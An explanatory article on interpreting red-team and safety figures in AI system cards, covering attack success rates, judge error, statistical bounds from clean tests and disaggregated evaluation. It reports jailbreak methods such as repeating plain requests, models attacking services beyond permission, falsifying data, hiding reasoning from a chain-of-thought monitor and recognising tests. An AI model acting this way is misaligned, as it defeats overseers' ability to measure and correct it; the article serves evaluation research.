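"We wanted to know whether someone without training in biology could get usable instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Eight microbiologists and four professional jailbreakers spent 600 hours attacking the public product with all filters on. Two specialists counted a reply as a success if it would have saved a novice at least a day's work. Ten of 500 attempts succeeded. Nine concerned laboratory equipment, and one, which we rated severe, concerned growth conditions. We then retrained the filter. A second team that had not seen the first team's attacks succeeded once in 500 attempts, and that success concerned equipment."

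None of this would help an attacker.

### What a 2% success rate means

Ten successes in 500 attempts give an attack success rate of 2%. But a real attacker doesn't have to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at 35 attempts. A success rate that looks reassuringly low in a table can therefore mean that anyone with a few hours to keep trying will probably succeed.

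The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose testers attack three models with the same 100 harmful requests, and each model fails in 2% of single attempts on average. The first has a 2% chance of failing on every request. The second has a 4% chance on half of the requests and never fails on the others. The third always fails on two requests and never on the other 98. The table shows the share of requests on which an attacker can expect at least one success.

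| Attempts per request | 2% chance on every request | 4% chance on half of them | Certain failure on two of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

A card that gives only the first row makes the three models look identical, even though the first will help with almost anything after enough attempts, while the third has two serious weaknesses that the developer could probably fix. To tell the models apart, a reader needs the rates for several different numbers of attempts on the same requests.

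Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment on two older Meta models. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. Under nearly all the settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the answers more random. The added randomness reduced the chance of success for many requests, but it also raised the chance for more requests from practically zero to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

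### When two rates can be compared

Buyers will want to compare developers' attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, argue that people make such comparisons far too readily. They set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful.

The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates have to measure comparable things. Huang and others, whose work Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, reported that their attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method on 31%. But they judged the older method on one answer per request and their own on the best of 392 answers. Even if a single attempt has only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. The new method may still be better, but those figures don't establish it.

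Simply repeating a request can be a surprisingly effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a published comparison of 17 attack methods and sent each one, undisguised, 50 times to a Meta model that the comparison had also tested. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests, while the best method in the comparison had reached 88%. The two figures come from different judges, so the gap between them isn't exact, but a card that reports success against a sophisticated attack should also report what happens when someone repeats a plain request.

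The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that the test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can fail this condition if some of its "harmful" requests aren't harmful. One of the same 160 requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering them would clearly break the rules in one case, wouldn't in two, and was borderline in seven. When a model gives helpful answers to harmless requests, the test counts them as successful attacks, which raises the model's attack success rate.

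The other common failure is in the judging. A person or, more often, a program has to decide whether each attack worked, and its mistakes change the rate:

reported rate = (share of real successes it recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

In an example from the paper, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it. Researchers cited in the paper found a similar problem with two real judges, which often labelled a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake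 with other models.

Judge errors inflate the measured attack success rate more as models improve and fewer attacks succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes will produce a measured rate of 3.9%, and about three quarters of the successes it counts will be false. A card should therefore give the judge's error rates for each model compared, along with the attack success rates.

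Two cards from different companies will rarely meet both conditions, because the requests, number of attempts, safeguards and judge would all have to match or differ too little to matter. Comparing a new model with its predecessor inside one card is safer, if the developer tested both in the same way and didn't choose the predecessor to suit the result. thezvi complains that Google's Argon report switches between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison model so that Argon always wins.

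### Who decides what counts as success

Even a judge that makes no mistakes has to decide what counts as harm. One model, asked to write fake news, produced an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A program that looks for refusal phrases finds none and counts the attack as successful, but a person might say the joke couldn't harm anyone.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to whichever program did the judging.

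To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues collected 1,040 answers that two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, had given under the same attack, and scored them with eight automated judges from the literature. The first author labelled every answer by hand, following a written rule, and found no real difference between the models, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The automated judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

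Two of the judges ranked the two models differently. One gave Llama 2 a success rate of 4.4% and Llama 3 a rate of 1.9%, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written. The other, OpenAI's moderation tool, gave Llama 2 3.5% and Llama 3 7.7%. Nearly all the extra "successes" it found for Llama 3 were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons. The first gap could easily be due to chance given the number of comparisons, but the second probably isn't.

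The success rate also depends on the pass mark. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5, as some published work does.

Readers can still usually trust a very large difference in attack success rates, but they should be wary of a difference of two or three percentage points. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and all of them found that a second, much stronger attack succeeded far more often than the first. The study is small. It uses only English prompts, one set of requests and two models that are years behind the current ones, and one person provided the human labels.

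A card should still state its rule for what counts as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues separate two criteria, whether the model did what the attacker wanted and whether the result could cause harm, and apply them differently by subject. For weapons and hacking, step-by-step instructions count even if they wouldn't work, whereas fake news counts only if someone might believe it. Another developer could reasonably choose a different rule.

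xAI does state a rule in its Grok 4.20 card. It measures whether a jailbreak makes the model answer requests that it would previously have refused. This keeps harmless requests from inflating the rate. But it has a side effect, which is that a model that refuses very little has few refusals to break and can look robust. The figure makes sense only next to the ordinary refusal rate, which xAI also measures.

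### What developers have published

How much a reader learns about Google's testing of Gemini 4 Argon depends on which document they open. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes such cards as "simple, structured overviews", and Argon's is 14 pages long. According to thezvi, the card reports that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", wording that thezvi writes "does not make me feel great". A reader can learn from it that Argon passed, but not how high the thresholds were, who attacked the model, for how long, or whether it passed easily.

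But Google also published a separate 217-page safety report, with chapters on outside testing, filter coverage and resistance to jailbreaks. The cyber results are kept apart from the chemical and biological ones. A buyer who keeps only the short card will have the conclusions without the evidence. Still, thezvi read the longer report closely and often found scores he had no way to interpret.

This is still much more than Google offered in 2025. Its first card for the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview came late and lacked details of red teaming. Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the gaps suggested Google hadn't finished its safety tests. He said Google might instead have started withholding results until a model was available to all its users. Either explanation was possible, and Google could have stated in the card which was correct.

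xAI describes its methods more fully than the Argon card's one-line verdict does. It names two public tests, one of malicious tasks for agents and one of prompt injection, alongside its private jailbreak set. It also discloses that outside evaluators received an early version of the model and tried to break through its refusals, mainly on catastrophic risks. But its description of the outside work doesn't include the number of people or hours. If those evaluators had found little, a reader couldn't tell whether the model was strong or the visit was short.

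### Is red teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues made the best-known version of this charge in 2024. They wrote that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. They accepted that companies might use red teaming well internally, but thought that in public debate it did more to calm regulators than to solve anything.

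The organisers of only three of the six red-teaming exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Outsiders could see the full set of attacks in just one case, where Anthropic had released all 38,961. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times without settling who should do it, what they should look for or what should happen to the results.

Red-team findings do seem to change models, which suggests that the charge doesn't apply to the practice itself. Google's *Responsibility & Safety* page credits automated red teaming with a significant increase in Gemini's protection against indirect prompt injection. The page gives no figure, and Google has an obvious interest in the claim. But thezvi, who is hard on much of the Argon report, calls that model's resistance to prompt injection "world class", which is what one would expect if Google had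 learned from years of automated attacks. In a second example, OpenAI trained Astra against attacker models, with some held back for testing.

The evidence that red teaming delayed or reshaped Argon's release is weaker. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that internal and external red teams had tested the safeguards before the wide release. At that point Google was giving the model only to selected cyber defenders. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google promised to gather feedback from early testers "as we iterate on guardrails" before giving everyone else access. So Google was testing and changing the safeguards during the same period, and most customers had to wait. But Google didn't link any specific finding to a specific change, and it could have made the same statement if the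 red teams had found nothing.

By contrast, red teaming didn't lead to a fix for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which still had a weakness that somebody had already found in the earlier model and made public. Struppek and colleagues tried the old jailbreak on it, and also found that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area they tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

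The charge therefore applies more to some of the reporting than to the practice. Attacks on a model do find real weaknesses, and at least some developers train on the results. But if a developer says only that a model met its launch thresholds, readers can't tell whether testers spent a month on serious attacks or an afternoon on easy ones. To answer the charge, a developer has to publish at least one finding, the change it led to and the result of the retest.

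## How much does a test with no failures prove?

Sometimes no attack succeeds in the retest, and the developer can report an attack success rate of 0%. Like a rate of 2%, this is an estimate from a limited number of attempts, and the true rate may well be higher.

### The rule of three

If testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses all of them could still have a failure rate of about 0.58% (3/520), or about 5,800 failures in a million similar requests.

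The 3 comes from the earlier formula for repeated attempts, by which a model with failure rate p passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were 0.58%, a test of 520 prompts would produce no failures only about one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 520 prompts can't show that.

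A reader can apply the rule to any card that gives the number of attempts. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had the model continue each one in a simulated environment. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and gave no run a 4, the level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. The bound is 3/54,218, or about 55 in a million, which is a hundred times tighter than AdvBench could give. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", but a reader can't calculate a bound from that without knowing the number of attempts.

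### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

Test results with no failures are informative only if an unsafe model would probably have failed at least once. Similarly, an angler who catches nothing in an hour learns a lot about the lake if fish there normally bite every few minutes, but almost nothing if they bite once a month.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a test result proves. It is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely either way, so the reader has learned nothing. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the result supports the conclusion that the model is acceptable. The reader multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe, as judged before the test, by the ratio to get the updated odds.

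Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the ratio for clean results. The paper is a July preprint by a single author at a security firm's research arm, but readers can check its main results with a calculator. Kaur compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that fails half as often. If their failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the unsafe model gets through 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time, and the acceptable one 77% of the time. Dividing 59% by 77% gives a ratio of 0.77. After this result, a reader who had put the chance that the model was unsafe at 50% should lower it to 44%.

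The table repeats the calculation for more common and rarer failures. The last column shows how many prompts without a failure are needed for a ratio of 0.1, which would lower the same reader's probability from 50% to 9%.

| Failure rates compared | Chance that the unsafe model passes all 520 | Chance that the acceptable model does | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% | Prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
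|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

The same result of no failures is therefore strong evidence in the first row and nearly worthless in the third. Kaur wrote the paper partly to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless, and the first row supports that answer, because a few hundred prompts are enough to test for failures that happen about once in a hundred requests.

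Kaur also calculates that in the first row a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as one observed failure, though both favour the acceptable model. In 520 prompts, the unsafe model would fail about five times on average and the acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure is fewer than either would usually produce. In the second row, a single failure counts against the model. It would raise the reader's belief that the model is unsafe from 50% to 61%, a larger change than the clean result's six points.

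These comparisons concern how often a model fails. Some readers want to know whether it can do something at all, such as write a usable procedure for growing a pathogen. Once testers have obtained that procedure and reproduced the result, no number of clean runs will show that the model lacks the ability. Developers also revise their views after failures. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, up from its earlier rating of very low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

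Clean results would still be weak evidence about rare failures if Kaur compared models that differed by more than a factor of two. If the acceptable model never failed, the ratio in the second row would be 0.59, and the reader's probability that the tested model is the worse one would fall from 50% to 37%.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts with a 50% chance that the model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should ask for a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe model fails 1% of the time, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. At one failure in 100,000 requests, the regulator would need about 921,000 clean prompts, and Kaur thinks developers should then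 stop enlarging their prompt sets and look for other kinds of evidence. Nobody has good figures on whether help with biological weapons is that rare, and Kaur doesn't claim that it is.

### Why a skilled campaign can prove more

Using a stronger test can provide more evidence, as can using more prompts. Suppose a team of experts spends two weeks trying to get a dangerous procedure out of a model, and that such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio for the model being unsafe is 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was unsafe would lower that estimate to 10% after this single trial.

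Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, so a ninefold change is 3.17 bits. To get the same amount of evidence for a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%, a developer would need to run about 4,400 stored prompts without a failure.

The campaign's failure is evidence of safety only if the campaign succeeds more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. If it succeeds against 90% of both, the ratio of its failure rates is 1 and its failure provides no evidence. This might happen if the team counts any vague hint as a success. With success rates of 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failed campaign in the first example. A high success rate against earlier unsafe models therefore doesn't prove that the team's failure this time is strong evidence.

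A developer can also exaggerate the evidence by counting each message as a separate trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, the messages aren't independent, so together they count as one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again without having seen the first expert's work.

The 90% and 10% are Kaur's illustrative figures, and no one has measured these rates for a real team. A developer would estimate the first rate by running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate against them. The second rate is harder to estimate because the developer first has to establish that some other model is acceptable.

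Developers often omit even simpler figures. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. The Astra card has several such pairs, so reporting has improved at least in places. But readers can't tell from one model's counts how often the same campaign would have succeeded against a worse model.

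### Duplicates, unrealistic tests and missed failures

The arithmetic so far assumes that every attempt is independent, but test writers often use templates to produce many versions of the same request. If 520 prompts are really 52 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the test is equivalent to only 52 independent attempts. The upper bound is then about 6%, ten times the figure the developer might have reported by counting all 520 prompts.

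Usually the versions agree only some of the time. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With ten versions and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274, and the bound rises from 0.58% to about 1.1%. This is an approximation, and a clean run can't supply the correlation, since every outcome in it is the same. The developer has to estimate it from a test in which some attempts succeeded.

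Sampling several answers to each prompt causes the same problem. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and that in one of the four cases about half the answers were harmful. The card didn't give the total number of harmful answers, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

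The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Some difference is intended, since attackers don't write like ordinary users. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so people outside the companies can't easily check whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

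One of Astra's best results, a test with no failures, supports only a narrow conclusion. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and hid a second copy of each answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. It built the test after its earlier models attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on difficult problems from the same benchmark. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the hidden copy 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 0% to support the claim that Astra is the company's most aligned model. But in the system card, OpenAI warns that the result doesn't establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere, because the test covers only two planted services during unusually hard problems.

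The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra with a similar temptation, simulating difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by slipping malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, it still attacked them in 2 of 500 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have about a two in three chance of showing no attacks.

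The graders can also miss failures. If they recognise only half of them, the bound for 520 prompts doubles to about 1.2%. A test with no failures has no false alarms, because graders would have recorded them as failures.

The much tighter bound from the 54,218 coding tasks assumes that the monitor caught every misaligned plan. The monitor judged Astra by its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor missed nine out of ten misaligned plans, the bound would be 550 in a million, not 55. Nobody knows its miss rate for real plans. The monitor's top level has been triggered only by false alarms and by artificial cases made to test it. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use.

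### Evaluation awareness

More attempts can compensate for a weak test, but not if the model recognises every attempt as a test. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If an unsafe model recognises half of such campaigns and behaves well in those, the success rate against it falls to 45%. A failed campaign then provides 0.71 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, and lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to only 38%. If the model recognises all of them, even a thousand failed campaigns provide no evidence that the model is safe.

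The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned in February that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. System cards from later in the year show the same trend. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5's expressed awareness of being tested as "significantly higher than in prior models". thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this awareness was much higher in Google's model too, with evidence in both directions on whether it affected the results. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

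Evaluators usually measure the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, measured this in six environments designed to bring out deception or sabotage. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures from that study.

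| Setting | Model | Runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real coding work by OpenAI staff | Several models | 0.76% |
| Simulated continuation of such work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated continuation of such work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's environments, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's environments, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
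| Apollo's environments, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Test of respect for warnings | Six models | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Comparable real use | The same six models | 4.6% to 23.5% |

Astra's rate was about five times as high in Apollo's environments as in the simulated coding work, so a single awareness figure for a model means little unless the reader knows which test it came from. All the figures also miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down, so they are probably too low. For a model that reveals less in its reasoning, they may be much too low.

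In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. By the rule of three, the second result puts the failure rate below 150 in a million. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it judged that with such high rates of awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

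OpenAI was more confident about its coding simulation, which it had checked in two ways. First, it excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, it asked another model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. That model chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. These checks make it more likely that Astra really behaves better than its predecessor, but they don't establish how often it misbehaves. The first check also can't exclude tasks in which Astra suspected a test but didn't say so in its written reasoning.

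Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK AI Security Institute noticed that Astra often considered whether the hacking exercise was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in reality. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. The institute also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real security incidents.

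Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use. Infobae reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' results depended on what they thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for the attack. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the instructions, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose or a wrong one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

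This is good evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. It is less useful for judging whether a model would hide a dangerous ability, since the study was about heeding warnings during ordinary work. The tests also matched real cases only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, accepts that awareness may lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use. It adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them. But newer models may recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to earlier ones, so a developer can't assume that last year's test still works.

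### What a developer can write after a clean result

If 520 attempts remain after removing near-duplicates and none is a failure, the developer can write, "Our graders found no failures in 520 independent attempts, so we are 95% confident that they would find failures in fewer than 0.58% of similar attempts under the same conditions." Those conditions include whether the model believed it was being tested, so the card should also give the awareness rate. The result does not support the claim that the model "does not provide this kind of help."

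## Which users and languages do the results cover?

A test result applies only to requests like those in the test, and different users write different requests. A hospital that uses the system to write letters to patients who read only Polish can learn little from a failure rate measured in English. Disaggregated evaluation gives separate results for each group of users and each condition, such as a language or a long conversation, instead of one average.

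Joy Buolamwini, whose face commercial systems had failed to detect, helped make the method well known. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female, and sorted the results by gender and skin type. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A program could do badly on darker-skinned faces and still get a good average on the usual test sets, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one set and 86.2% of another.

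### What an average hides

Suppose a model fails on 40% of requests from 2% of its users and on 1% of requests from everyone else. If each user makes one request, the overall failure rate is

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.78%

The average success rate is therefore high, about 98.2%, but the failures are concentrated in the small group. Among a million users, the 20,000 people in that group (2%) would experience 8,000 of the 17,800 failures (45%).

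The average can improve while results get worse for the small group. If an update raises that group's failure rate to 60% and halves everyone else's to 0.5%, the overall success rate rises from 98.2% to 98.3%.

A random sample of users would include too few people from the small group to measure its failure rate precisely. A sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them. If the model failed 8 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the group's failure rate would run from about 22% to 61%. With 400 people from the group and the same failure rate, it would run from about 35% to 45%. So a developer needs to test more people from small groups than their share of users would suggest, then weight each group's results by its share of users when calculating the average. Without weighting, a test split evenly between the small group and everyone else would give a misleading overall failure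 rate of 20.5%.

### Which groups matter

A general-purpose model has too many kinds of users to list, but a few groups deserve attention in almost any card.

Language is the most obvious division, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another. Dialect and style can matter too. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, cite research showing that a language model may answer the same question differently depending on how the user phrases it.

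Children and teenagers need different answers than adults do on some subjects. OpenAI applies stricter limits for them on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and access to age-restricted goods. People in crisis are harder to test for, because they may not say they are in danger. OpenAI notes that the risk is often clear only from the whole conversation. A test that uses only single messages would miss those cases.

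Disabled users may depend on the model for information they can't check themselves. A blind person who asks what is on a medicine label, for example, can't compare the answer with the label. Professionals can check more, but they may act on a specialist answer straight away. A wrong dose in a doctor's notes can do more harm than the same mistake in a casual chat.

Many cards include a bias test, but it rarely shows how well the model serves any of these groups. A typical bias test checks whether the model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about, say, disabled people. The model could pass and still be nearly useless to someone who uses a screen reader. Gender Shades, by contrast, measured how well the programs worked on the people concerned.

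### Test data, judges and users

A result can involve three groups of people: those whose words or images are in the test, those who judged the answers, and those who will use the product. Suppose a developer machine-translates 500 English health questions into Polish, then translates the answers back into English for doctors to grade. The card could truthfully report a Polish test, even though no Polish patient wrote any of the questions and no Polish speaker judged whether the answers were clear.

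For its self-harm tests, Anthropic wrote artificial messages in three groups: clear risk, harmless requests such as questions about suicide prevention research, and unclear intent. Artificial messages can cover situations that are rare in real use, but they may not match how people in distress write. OpenAI's tests for under-18s draw on real use of its products, so they are probably closer to how users write. However, they can't represent people who don't use ChatGPT yet, and OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases.

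System cards often give less detail about who graded the answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The headcount doesn't show how many of them graded answers, or in which languages.

### What current cards cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a good deal on children and people in crisis. Their coverage of languages and bias is less alike.

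| Subject | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Anthropic: Claude cards, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | No heading on languages in the first nine chapters | A section on factual honesty in several languages, in the February card for Opus 4.6 |
| Children and teenagers | Six categories of under-18 tests | A section on child safety |
| Self-harm and crisis | Simulated long conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | Sections on suicide and self-harm, and on eating disorders |
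| Bias | No heading on bias in the first nine chapters | Sections on political bias and on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a test from 2022 |

Results by language may be inside a general test of harmful requests, so a reader may not find them from the headings alone. But OpenAI's descriptions of the Astra tests for harmful requests, teenagers and mental health don't name the languages of the conversations. They don't give the number of conversations either, so a reader can't tell how much chance might have affected the scores. The section on factual honesty in the Opus 4.6 card covers whether answers are true or false, but a model that answers truthfully in Hindi may still fail to refuse dangerous requests in that language.

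Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Separate category scores are much more useful than one "teen safety" score, but each still combines all ages under 18. A 9-year-old and a 17-year-old may need very different answers, and the model could respond well to one and badly to the other.

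For the simulated mental health conversations, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policies. The worst message may affect a user in crisis more than the average one, so the share of conversations with no unsafe message would be a better guide. If 98% of the model's messages were safe, about a third of conversations with 20 such messages would include at least one unsafe message, assuming the messages were independent.

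The Astra card also partly separates health professionals from the general public. On HealthBench Professional, meant for clinicians' uses, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for length, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 58.3 on the general HealthBench and 36.6 on a harder version. A hospital would learn more from these results than from a single health score, but the results table has no breakdown by medical specialty or language.

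Anthropic's summaries vary in how much they combine results from different areas. In July, Anthropic described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 across its usage policy, wellbeing, child safety and bias tests, so someone who read only the summary couldn't tell whether one of those areas had got worse. In its more specific June summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety.

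Anthropic added that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, had largely dealt with these problems. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a service gives the model before the user's first message. A hospital that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt, so its patients wouldn't automatically get that improvement. The result therefore depends on the product as well as the user.

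"Child safety" can also mean stopping the spread of abuse images, a separate task from protecting young users. In November 2026, OpenAI released a program that detects such images, with a model card that included evaluation details. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, called this a rare move in a field where platforms had relied on a few opaque programs. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell led the original work on model cards.

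Older reports covered bias unevenly. Vladimirova and colleagues found that the reports on Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-5 mentioned results from standard bias tests, while DeepSeek's report on its third model had little or no explicit discussion of bias. They concluded that even the companies that published results gave too little detail for anyone to compare them.

### When outsiders tested the teen product

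OpenAI ran Astra's under-18 tests with the protections for that age group switched on. In real use, those protections apply only if OpenAI knows or predicts that the user is under 18.

For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk", although some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*, accounts registered to adults didn't switch to the under-18 version even when testers said they were 13. A teenager who uses a parent's account may therefore get none of the protections that were on during OpenAI's tests.

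The institute also wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists decided that 201 called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases before the launch and 23% after. References to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. A ten-point drop across about 200 prompts is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce.

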